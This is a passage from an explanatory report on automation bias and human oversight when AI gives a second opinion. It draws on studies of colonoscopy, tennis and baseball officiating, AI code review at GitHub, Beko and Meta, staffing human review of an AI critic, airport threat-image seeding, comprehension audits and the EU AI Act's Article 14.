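Timing the readers would help show whether it did. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study of staffing, puts the usual reading time at 30 to 60 seconds per examination and describes AI's potential to shorten it as "largely unexplored". Experiments outside routine screening disagree on whether AI shortens or lengthens reading time. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a Swedish experiment with many more cancers than usual, AI cut the average time for a double reading from 21 to 13 seconds. Readers caught 7% fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers mention an earlier experiment in which reading time rose from 63 to 72 seconds.

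### Colonoscopy without the AI

Long exposure to AI might also change how people work when it is switched off. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen during the search. The usual quality measure is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Augmentation or erosion* reports on a 2025 study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their hospitals began using it routinely. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Doctors may have grown used to waiting for the software to point things out and searched less actively without it. They may also have lost some of their skill at recognising adenomas, but the detection rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

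The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. The study compared two periods without randomising when doctors gained access to AI, so the patients or the hospitals' workload could have changed between them. A drop of six percentage points is worrying, but a study with a better comparison group would need to find it too before it could be called a known harm of AI.

Even if the effect is real, patients do not necessarily do worse while the AI is on. In a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues, described in the same review, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The risk is mainly to patients whose doctors have come to depend on AI and then have to work without it. The effect could also matter when the software is running but misses a growth, since the doctor's own search is then the only protection.

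### Line calls in tennis

Professional tennis provides an unusually good record of people working under review by a machine. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Its makers report an average error of 3.6 mm. If Hawk-Eye contradicts the officials, the call changes and a stadium screen shows everyone the mistake. This is post-decision review, but only of the calls that players choose to challenge.

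Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments held before players could challenge calls, so Almog and colleagues could compare officials' accuracy with and without review. The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, covers 109 men's singles matches without review and 589 with it. The researchers worked out many of the officials' original calls from what happened next. If a player hit a ball out and still won the point, for instance, the officials must have called it in.

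| Balls | Change in the rate of mistakes under review | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Landed up to 20 mm out | +8.6 points | 3.4 |
| Landed up to 20 mm in | −4.1 points | 3.4 |
| Landed 20 to 40 mm in | −7.7 points | 2.7 |
| All balls within 100 mm of the line | −1.1 points | 0.8 |
| Serves within 100 mm | 0.0 points | 0.9 |
| Other shots within 100 mm | −2.3 points | 1.2 |

Officials started giving close balls the benefit of the doubt, wrongly calling more balls in and fewer out. Taken alone, the 4.1-point fall could be due to chance, but the contrast between balls just outside the line and those just inside it is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.03). When the researchers compare only tournaments that appear in both periods, the contrast shrinks from 14.5 to 10.2 points and becomes less certain (p = 0.15).

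Officials probably shifted towards calling balls in because of what happens after a reversal. Correcting a mistaken "in" call usually just gives the point to the other player. When officials wrongly call a ball out, they have already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, which can cause another argument. Officials weren't simply avoiding the mistakes most likely to be exposed, since review corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls and only 22% of mistaken "out" calls.

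Umpires also adjusted during matches. After a call was reversed, they were less likely to repeat the same kind of mistake on later close balls, and the adjustment was larger after a wrong "out" call. Challenges don't happen at random, so this is only supporting evidence, but it doesn't depend on comparing different tournaments.

It is less clear whether the umpires also took more care. Their mistake rate within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, about 8% of the original rate, but the standard error was 0.8, so the fall is not statistically significant. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reported the same 8% fall as an established improvement. The estimate has barely changed since then, but the researchers now treat it more cautiously.

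The change of threshold could by itself have reduced mistakes slightly. Without review, officials called good balls out more often than they called bad balls in, so calling more close balls in corrected a bias. A simple calculation suggests that removing this bias would cut total mistakes by only about 1%, assuming that officials' errors in judging position follow a bell curve and that balls land evenly on both sides of the line. So if the 8% fall is real, most of it must have come from something else, such as closer attention or learning from the reversals.

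The pattern across shots gives a little more support to the idea that officials paid closer attention. The mistake rate on balls 20 to 100 mm from the line fell by about two percentage points for both serves and other shots, and both falls were statistically reliable. But on serves within 20 mm of the line, it rose by 7.3 percentage points. Serves are much faster than other shots, and officials already know when and roughly where to look, so trying harder may not help them on the closest ones.

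Broadcasters also showed Hawk-Eye replays before players could challenge calls, so officials working without review already knew that viewers might see their mistakes. This may have left less room for further improvement.

### Balls and strikes in baseball

Major League Baseball adopted a similar system in 2026, after seven years of trials. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it didn't. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge if the system overturns the call. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports that 47% of fans preferred challenges, 30% preferred human umpires alone and 23% wanted full automation.

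Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026. They describe an umpire's calls near each edge of the zone with a curve:

P(strike) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + α)/σ))

where d is how many inches inside the edge the pitch was. The value of α shows where umpires place the edge, so it works like a decision threshold. The value of σ shows how blurred that edge is. An umpire who pays closer attention should have a smaller σ, while one who merely becomes stricter about strikes changes only α.

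In 2026 the edge moved further inwards than the trend of the previous 11 seasons predicted, but σ stayed on its trend. Umpires called 33% to 50% fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone, depending on the type of pitch. They did not generally get better at recognising pitches inside the zone, and they wrongly called balls 36% more often than before on changeups, which are slower pitches meant to deceive the batter.

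Umpires had been getting more consistent for years, and σ for the most common fastball in 2026 was about what that trend predicted. It was 0.82 inches, compared with an average of 1.00 from 2015 to 2025. At those values, umpires would call a strike on 23% and 27%, respectively, of pitches that were an inch outside their own edge. Without the trend, a simple comparison with earlier years could make this difference look like greater care under review.

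The shift in the edge may not be a response to review either, because the league redefined the strike zone at the same time. Lee and colleagues measure every season against the same zone and adjust for the change in the official one, but they still can't fully separate the effect of umpires' fear of being overturned from the effect of the new rule. Every umpire also came under the system at once, so there is no comparison group.

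Changes within games avoid much of this problem. After the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires widened their zone at that edge, compared with umpires whose calls the system had upheld (p = 0.014). After it changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to tighten the zone, but that could be chance. Neither change was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, though the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a small lasting effect. The blur of the edge did not change consistently. Almog and colleagues also cite a second 2026 study, by Michopoulos and colleagues, which found that umpires' thresholds can shift within a game when the pressure from possible challenges is uneven.

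The tennis and baseball records show no sign of loafing. They contain weak evidence that officials took more care, nearly all of it from tennis, and clearer evidence that they changed their threshold for making one call instead of the other. The lack of a larger rise in effort is notable because a second checker should make people try harder when having a mistake exposed is worse for them than making one that nobody notices, and public reversal seems close to that condition.

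The absence of loafing among sports officials may not carry over to hospitals, because review gave the officials little protection against their own mistakes. Review corrected only about a third of mistaken "in" calls in tennis and a fifth of mistaken "out" calls. In baseball, batting teams with a challenge available used it on only 19% to 30% of the calls that were wrong by one to three inches, and fielding teams on 31% to 65%. A radiologist whose software checks every scan has much more reason to expect it to catch what she misses, and she is usually not corrected in front of a crowd.

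## Records from software projects that adopted AI reviewers

Software projects keep fuller records of how work is checked than hospitals do, because every comment and approval stays attached to the code. In a human review, another programmer comments on a proposed code change, called a pull request, and decides whether to approve it. An AI reviewer also comments on the change, usually within minutes, but a person normally makes the final decision.

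People may review code differently because an AI has given a second opinion on it or because an AI wrote it. Many companies started using AI for both jobs at about the same time, so the two effects are often impossible to separate in their records.

### GitHub's Copilot reviewer

GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, released its Copilot reviewer in February 2025. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied maintainers, the people who review and approve changes to a project, over the following year. Of these maintainers, 689 used the reviewer and 1,902 did not. They worked on 3,937 active projects, written mainly in the programming language Python.

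The researchers measured how each maintainer's monthly work changed after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among maintainers who had not yet adopted the tool. This removes trends that affected everyone, such as the general growth in code.

After projects adopted AI reviewers, maintainers reviewed about 10% more requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Submissions from human accounts rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%. Most of these bots follow fixed rules for routine tasks, so the rise in their submissions is not mainly due to AI writing code.

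The percentages are rough because Xu and colleagues added one to every count to deal with zeros before taking logarithms. The average maintainer reviews very few bot submissions in a month, so a 5% rise in the count plus one would mean about two-thirds more bot submissions.

Human submissions jumped in the first month, then returned to their earlier level and eventually fell below the comparison group's, while bot submissions kept growing. Human submissions also got smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer files.

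The extra comments could reflect greater effort, particularly since people's requests had become smaller. But it is unclear whether the count includes Copilot's own comments, which could have raised it even if the maintainers wrote no more than before. Even if people wrote the extra comments, some may have been replies to the AI. In the experiment with 29 developers, an AI's review also drew people's comments towards the lines it had flagged.

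Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, which makes the rise in submissions harder to interpret. A maintainer expecting a busy month before a release might turn on an AI reviewer to cope, and the extra requests would then look like a result of the tool. The findings were similar when the researchers excluded requests that project owners had submitted to their own projects, but this doesn't rule out the problem. A further check, based on how heavily each maintainer used Copilot, gives an estimate for human submissions of 0.216 with a standard error of 0.234. The paper marks this estimate as highly significant, but it is smaller than its standard error, so either the marking is wrong or one of the numbers is a misprint.

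Pull requests from people were merged slightly faster if Copilot had reviewed them, while those from bots were merged more slowly. Faster merging is ambiguous evidence about effort. A maintainer may approve a request sooner because the AI helped the author fix its problems, or because she checked it less carefully herself.

### How total work can rise while each change gets less

Total review work is the number of changes multiplied by the effort each one takes. An AI reviewer could therefore attract more submissions and leave people with more work overall but less time for each change. Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors submit more when they can expect quick and predictable feedback.

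The earlier model of one reviewer shows how this might happen. A longer queue raises c, the model's penalty for each second she spends on an item. Without AI, she spends 46 seconds per item and misses 10% of flaws. If c doubles, she spends 32 seconds and misses 20%. If she also has twice as many items to check, her total time goes up by 40% even though she spends 30% less on each one. This can happen even if she doesn't trust the AI or read its comments.

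With 10% more requests, the Copilot maintainers could have spent up to 9% less time on each one without reducing their total time. Nobody measured their time, but the rise in comments per request gives no reason to think they reviewed each one less carefully.

### One average, three different projects

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) compared three software projects at Beko, a Turkish maker of home appliances, before and after the company introduced an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. The data covered 4,335 pull requests, of which 1,568 had an AI review. Human reviewers' comments fell from an average of 0.31 per pull request to 0.28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The direction of the change differed between projects.

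| Project | Human comments per request, before and after | Average time to close a request, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Online sales portal | 0.14, 0.29 | 2 h 48 min, 4 h 38 min |
| Business management platform | 0.37, 0.08 | 6 h 6 min, 3 h 7 min |
| Hub for AI tools | 0.50, 0.49 | 20 h 22 min, 30 h 51 min |
| All three | 0.31, 0.28 | 5 h 52 min, 8 h 20 min |

On the management platform, reviewers wrote about a fifth as many comments as before and requests closed in half the time, as one might expect if people were leaving the checking to the AI. On the sales portal, comments doubled and requests took longer to close. Both changes in comments were statistically significant. An employer who looked only at the average would have missed that effort may have fallen in one team and risen in another.

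Both results have other possible explanations. The study had no comparison group, and the teams' work may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI. The AI left 3.65 comments per request, over ten times as many as people did, and authors marked nearly three-quarters of a sample of these as resolved. Some authors changed their code before a human reviewer had commented, which may have left less for people to find. Requests may have taken longer to close mostly because authors were dealing with the AI's comments, rather than because reviewers were taking more care.

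Human reviewers also wrote few comments before the AI arrived, so there was little room for a drop. They averaged 0.31 comments per request, which means at least two-thirds of requests had no human comment. One developer did worry that reviewers would relax on the assumption that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". We would expect this reasoning behind automation bias, although a single survey answer can't show how common it was.

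### Thinner reviews and missing reviews

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on records the company provided of 196,212 requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Share of all requests | Before | After |
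|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Labelled as written by AI | near zero | about 90% |

Written comments fell for two reasons. People reviewed a smaller share of requests, and they wrote comments on a smaller share of those they did review, down from about 44% to 31%. If that share had stayed at 44%, the drop in reviews alone would have cut the share of all requests with a written comment from 39% to 30%. The lower rate of commenting on reviewed requests would then explain the rest of the drop, from 30% to 21%.

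By this rough calculation, missing reviews and thinner reviews each account for about half of the fall. But it assumes that the requests people no longer reviewed would have attracted as many comments as the rest. If most were simple changes that someone would have approved without comment, thinner reviews account for more than half.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong, especially if the author had already fixed what the AI pointed out. Still, the number of requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer did more reviews in total, but she still wrote comments in about three a month, while her silent approvals roughly doubled.

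We can't tell how much of this was a response to the AI reviewer. AI-written code rose from almost nothing to about 90% of requests over the same period, and a shortage of reviewers could have produced this pattern even without a second opinion. The company also began to approve some requests automatically after an AI review, so some human reviews disappeared because the policy changed, not because reviewers put in less effort.

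He and colleagues compared AI-written requests with other requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, AI-written requests were no less likely than others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. This suggests that people checked AI-written code at least as carefully as other code from the same period. A similar comparison between requests with and without an AI review would be more relevant to second opinions, but the researchers do not report one.

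Quality showed no sign of a sudden drop. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and authors were not disproportionately likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. These measures could easily miss security holes or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

### Deliberate replacement at Meta

Meta uses a system called RADAR to decide which code changes can skip human review. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), the company built it because human reviewers could no longer keep up. In a year, the number of changes per developer grew by 51%, and the amount of code in each change submitted by a person roughly doubled.

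RADAR first applies fixed rules that exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting law. A statistical model then ranks each change by how likely it is to cause a serious failure. A language model also reads the code and can approve it only if its confidence is at least eight out of ten and it finds only kinds of change that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code or adding tests.

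The limits depend on who wrote the change. By default, a change by a person must rank among the 5% least risky. If it passes, its author can release it immediately and have someone review it afterwards. Changes that meet stricter criteria need no human review. Changes by automated tools must usually rank among the safest 20%, or the safest half if the tool has a good record. These can go live without human review, though someone can still reject them during a short delay. Some mechanical edits skip even the AI review because people have already approved that type of edit.

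RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and released about 332,000. Engineers undid the released changes a third as often as other changes, and the released changes caused serious failures a fiftieth as often. RADAR handles only changes that already look safe, so these rates don't show that AI review is safer than human review.

The selection could account for a large gap. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause failures. At that setting, the other 90% would fail about one-fourteenth as often as the flagged changes, even if no one reviewed any of them. A fairer test would also send a random sample of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers to see what they find. The paper also reports that RADAR lowered the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a 100% cut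 would bring the time to zero.

When Meta skips a human review, reviewers spend no effort on that change by design, so skipped reviews can't be used to judge whether people relax when they know an AI has also looked. RADAR is supposed to free reviewers for riskier changes, and they may well spend longer on those. But, as with content moderators, the average time per human review would rise anyway once the easy items left the queue. To find out whether reviewers were trying harder, Meta would have to compare changes of similar difficulty.

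### Fewer comments on each line of code

Another large set of records concerns AI writing code and contains little about AI reviewing it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors test whether AI developers understand their own work. The paper analyses 2,135 public code repositories (stores of a project's code) from 224 organisations that work on AI. It compares early 2024, before tools that could write whole changes were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

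In early 2024, human reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines of code in the requests they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.82 on requests with no detected AI use and 1.44 on requests with detected AI use. The share of requests with no detected AI use that received a human review hardly changed, staying just under 80%.

Much of the fall in comments per line reflects growth in the amount of code. The average reviewed request with no detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600. Comments per request fell from about 1.45 to 1.10, or 24%, compared with 54% for comments per line. Neither measure is clearly right. A request with twice as many lines can contain more bugs, but it doesn't necessarily need twice as many comments, particularly since the line counts include automatically generated files.

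The researchers found traces of AI in about 17% of requests by the second quarter of 2026, but many tools leave no trace, so people had probably used AI for some requests in the group without traces too. The fall is consistent with people paying less attention to each line, but bigger requests, fewer obvious mistakes and AI reviewers taking over some routine comments could also have contributed.

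The share of requests that people reviewed fell most sharply for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so much of the drop came from changes in which projects were in the data. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume and did not check whether they used AI.

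*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 GitHub pull requests known to come from AI tools. Of these, 61% received no review, and in most of the remaining cases only AI tools took part. In repositories with both AI-written and human-written requests, at least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

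The comments themselves differed more. About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written requests in those repositories were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written requests. The number of human comments can therefore overstate how much people evaluate the code. The rest included detailed criticism but also messages like "thanks", so counting only those comments wouldn't measure checking accurately either.

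### What reviewers report

Reviewers describe themselves as more careful with AI-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people experienced in code review, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of the 200 who gave a substantive answer about which practices they had adopted or dropped, 62.5% described deeper checks, such as running the code themselves or looking for unusual cases. One had stopped "glancing over boilerplate and test additions" and now gave them maximum scrutiny.

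Respondents also said they would demand more before approving AI-written code than human-written code, when both had passed their automatic tests. For a change meant to reorganise code without affecting what it did, 52% said they were likely to accept a human-written version without further explanation, but only 20% said this of an AI-written one. Question order and a difference in wording may have exaggerated the gap.

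These answers and the falling number of comments could both be accurate. A reviewer might carefully check the AI-written requests she accepts while refusing to start on others. Nearly two-thirds of respondents said they would postpone or skip an AI-written request with a vague description, and about half would do so for a very large one not broken into clear parts. More than half also reported a moderate or significant increase in the number of requests they had to review. Reviewers can be stricter about AI-written code than about other code and still have less time for each change than two years ago.

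Some behavioural evidence supports the claim that reviewers take more care with AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found slightly more comments on AI-written requests, and Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. But reviewers may need extra rounds because the code is worse or harder to follow. Reviewers' own accounts can also be misleading, as some were in the eye-tracking experiment with code labelled as AI-written.

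The survey covers AI second opinions only briefly. Eighteen respondents said they had started using AI to help with reviews, in some cases so that people could concentrate on design and risk. If they do spend the time that way, the AI has shifted their effort to harder problems. Counting comments would not detect this shift, because one objection to a program's design may take an hour of thought and replace ten remarks about spelling.

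## Staffing human review of AI systems

Companies that use AI to write code or answer customers can have a second AI, called a critic, look for flaws in the output before people review it. The number of reviewers a company needs depends partly on how many flaws they catch when they can see that the critic found none.

### Ten thousand outputs a day

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day, 100 of them flawed, and an AI critic catches 85 of those. Human reviewers are mainly useful for catching the other 15. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers caught 71% of the AI's missed cancers when working without it and 39% when they could see its results. At those rates, reviewers would miss about 4 of the 15 flaws if they worked without seeing the critic's verdicts, and about 9 if they saw the verdicts first.

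At one minute per output, blind review takes 167 hours a day. Reviewers who can see the critic's verdict would probably work a little faster. In the Wikipedia experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, showing people the AI's assessment cut their time by about 8%. The same reduction here would bring the total to 153 hours. If each person reviews for six hours a day, the company needs 28 people for blind review and 26 for advice-first review.

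Blind review also needs someone to arbitrate when reviewers and the critic disagree. Suppose each wrongly flags 5% of the sound outputs, independently of the other, and reviewers also catch 71% of the flaws the critic catches. They would then disagree about 976 outputs a day, of which only 35 are flawed. At two minutes each, arbitration would add 33 hours a day, bringing the total to 199 hours.

Blind review therefore takes 46 hours more than advice-first review and catches about five more flaws, or nearly ten hours per extra flaw. If the false alarm rate were 1% instead of 5%, arbitration would take 8 hours, and each extra flaw would take just over four. False alarms can add more hours to blind review than reviewers would save by seeing the critic's verdict.

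All these figures assume that people act on every correct flag. With a 5% false alarm rate, only 85 of the critic's 580 flags are correct, so people may get used to dismissing them. If they wrongly dismissed a tenth of the correct ones, they would miss another eight or nine flaws, almost as many as advised reviewers miss among the flaws the critic didn't catch.

### How much depends on the borrowed rates

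The 71% and 39% figures are rough even for mammography, because they come from ten readers and 14 cancers, and every reader worked without AI first. Detection rates for code or customer emails could be very different. When they worked without AI, the readers knew that no software was checking the same images. Blind reviewers in a company would know about the critic, and might relax even though they couldn't see its verdict.

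| Change to the example | Flaws that escape, blind | Flaws that escape, advice-first |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| Advised reviewers catch 55% of what the critic misses | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Blind reviewers relax and catch 55% | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| Critic catches 70 flaws | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| Critic catches 95 flaws | 1.5 | 3.1 |

A week after the mammography experiment appeared, the same journal published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* Both results can be true because AI can help with the cancers it finds and do harm with those it misses. The staffing calculation includes the benefit by crediting both plans with all 85 flaws the critic catches.

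Correlated errors could change the result more than anything in the table. The 71% applies only to cancers the AI missed, so it already reflects any tendency of people and AI to miss the same ones. A company is more likely to know how often its reviewers catch flaws in general. If they catch 71% of all flaws and their misses are unrelated to the critic's, 4.4 flaws escape. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to 6.0 under the formula given earlier. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to 9.2, at which point blind review would do no better than advice-first review does in the original example.

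People don't naturally allow for this overlap. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train AI to focus on information people aren't already using, even if the result isn't the most accurate AI possible. In our example, a critic that caught only 80 flaws, but whose misses were unrelated to the reviewers', would let 5.8 through under blind review. The critic that catches 85 would let 9.2 through if its misses had a 0.3 correlation with the reviewers'.

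### Four staffing plans

A company can hide the critic's verdict on a random share of outputs and show it on the rest, or it can have people review only the outputs where the AI is uncertain. The table assumes a 5% false alarm rate and that the verdict is hidden on a random 10% of outputs.

| Plan | Hours a day | Flaws that escape | What the company learns about human detection |
|---|---|---|---|
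| Everyone advised | 153 | 9.2 | Very little |
| Everyone blind | 199 | 4.4 | How often people and the critic disagree, and who is right |
| Random blind share | 158 | 8.7 | How much advice changes what people find |
| People only where the AI is uncertain | 25 | 8.6 to 14 | Nothing about the outputs they don't see |

When everyone sees the critic's verdict, a reviewer who accepts it without looking leaves the same record as one who checks carefully and agrees. The company can count the flaws she finds that the critic missed, but it doesn't know how many the critic missed in total.

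Blind review allows a rough estimate of the total. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If people find 71 flaws, the critic finds 85 and both find the same 60, the estimated total is

71 × 85 / 60 ≈ 100

The estimate works only if the misses are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.3, people and the critic would both find 65 of the same flaws and would find 91 in total. The formula would then estimate a total of about 93 flaws, suggesting that two had been missed when the real number was nine. The more blind spots the reviewers and the critic shared, the more the estimate would falsely reassure a company that relied on it.

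The random blind share takes only five more hours a day than advising everyone. Since chance decides which outputs people review blind, both groups should contain the same proportion of flaws. The company can therefore compare how many flaws people find that the critic missed, per thousand outputs, without knowing how many they overlook. But such flaws are rare, so it would take about eight weeks to have an 80% chance of confirming a gap as large as the one between 71% and 39%. Blind work also gives people practice without the AI, which may be valuable if the fall in adenoma detection among doctors working without AI was a real loss of skill.

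The plan that takes the fewest hours sends people 1,500 outputs a day: the 580 that the critic flags and the 920 others it is least sure about. If those 920 include nine of the 15 flaws the critic missed, and people catch 71% of those nine, 8.6 flaws escape. That is slightly fewer than under the plan that advises everyone, and it takes a sixth of the hours. If the critic's confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, the 920 include only one or two of the missed flaws, and 14 escape. To match the plan that advises everyone, the 920 would have to include about 55% of the missed flaws.

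In the DeepMind fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues used human ratings only where the AI's confidence was low, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's search results and evidence. The 89.3% and 91.3% figures rely on majority votes among several raters, so each uncertain sentence took more than one person's time.

A broader test gave a much smaller gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) compared online participants with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. Routing questions to people or the AI by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing would have added nearly nine percentage points. The AI's confidence differed too little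 between its right and wrong answers to identify those questions.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes using experts' evaluations of AI outputs to set rules for which outputs to release and which to send to people, while limiting the error rate among those released. It also derives a lower bound on the human effort this takes. A simple calculation shows why the effort can be substantial. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 released outputs is flawed, experts would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen released outputs and find no flaws. At a minute each, that would take 50 hours, assuming the experts miss no flaws.

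### Seeded flaws and airport baggage

A company can measure detection faster by seeding flaws, because it knows how many there are and can count the ones reviewers miss.

In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to remarks by the psychologist Donald Broadbent in 1964 about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports later adopted it on a large scale. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration had introduced software that inserts pictures of guns and other threats into X-ray images of real bags and records how screeners respond. Officials hoped the software would make screeners more diligent as well as test them.

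Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million tests in which software added a fictional threat to a bag. The tests covered 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software aimed to add a fictional threat to 2.9% of bags. When a screener pressed a button to report a threat, the software immediately showed whether it was fictional.

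Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, in which someone tried to carry a real prohibited item through security. However, screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fictional ones. Earlier research at an international airport found that screeners considered about a third of the inserted images unrealistic. Seeded flaws are therefore better for comparing people or working arrangements than for estimating how many real flaws reviewers miss.

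A company could test whether seeing the critic's verdict lowers detection by randomly assigning seeded flaws to blind and advised reviews. It would need about 37 seeded flaws in each group to distinguish 71% detection from 39% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. It would need about 142 per group if advice lowered detection only to 55%, and about 350 per group for a drop of ten percentage points. These group sizes are for the whole team combined, and they assume that each result is independent. The company would need more flaws if it kept reusing a few that were unusually easy or difficult.

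Judging individual reviewers takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener were enough for basic reliability, meaning about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Where scores have consequences such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 80%, which took 159 to 324 tests. If our company planted 100 flaws a day across the work of its 28 reviewers, each reviewer would need nearly six weeks to see 100.

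The airport's tests also became less informative over time, because average detection rose and left less room to distinguish good screeners from very good ones. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only some of the images each year. The airport also had no usable record of individual screeners' false alarms. A company would need one, because a reviewer who flagged everything would score perfectly on detection.

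Seeding can change how reviewers search. In our example, 100 seeded flaws a day would make flaws without a critic's warning nearly eight times as common. Research on rare targets suggests that reviewers would become more willing to report such flaws, which is one reason airports use seeding. But a company that seeded flaws for a month and then stopped would probably overestimate how well reviewers did for the rest of the year.

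The seeded flaws should also resemble the ones the critic misses. Misses that customers reported are a good source, though they overrepresent flaws that people can notice. If a company planted obvious errors and suppressed the critic's warnings about them, reviewers would think the critic was worse than it is. They might then check more, as the recruiters with a weaker AI did, but the test would no longer measure how they respond to the real critic.

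### Auditing what people understand

Seeded flaws work less well for AI research, where the work under review may be a new way of training a model and the most serious mistake may be one nobody has thought of. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for companies developing the most advanced AI. Anthropic had reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve a result without understanding it.

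In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it before notifying the people responsible. Those people then attend a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes, to explain how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. Between them, they must understand every important aspect of the work, but nobody has to explain more about why a neural network behaves as it does than the field knows.

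The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures could lead the company to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal, and managers are not supposed to punish individuals for a poor result.

If a fraction f of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is

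1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 audits when f is 25% and 90 when f is 5%. The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 70%, a company would need 24 audits instead of 17. Finding one failure doesn't show how common failures are, so a company would need more audits to tell whether understanding was declining.

Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make people check more carefully beforehand, and cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues on perceived accountability. The flight experiments with students and pilots gave mixed evidence for this effect. But the audits fit Lerner and Tetlock's conditions fairly well, because people know in advance that they may have to explain themselves and can't easily guess what the auditors want to hear. The incentive would be weak if a company with thousands of projects held only 17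 audits a quarter.

No one has tried comprehension audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. Auditors would also need deep technical knowledge and might depend on the audited company for income or access. Even a good audit would measure comprehension rather than detection, since a team could explain its design perfectly and still have missed a bug in the code.

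### What European law requires

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

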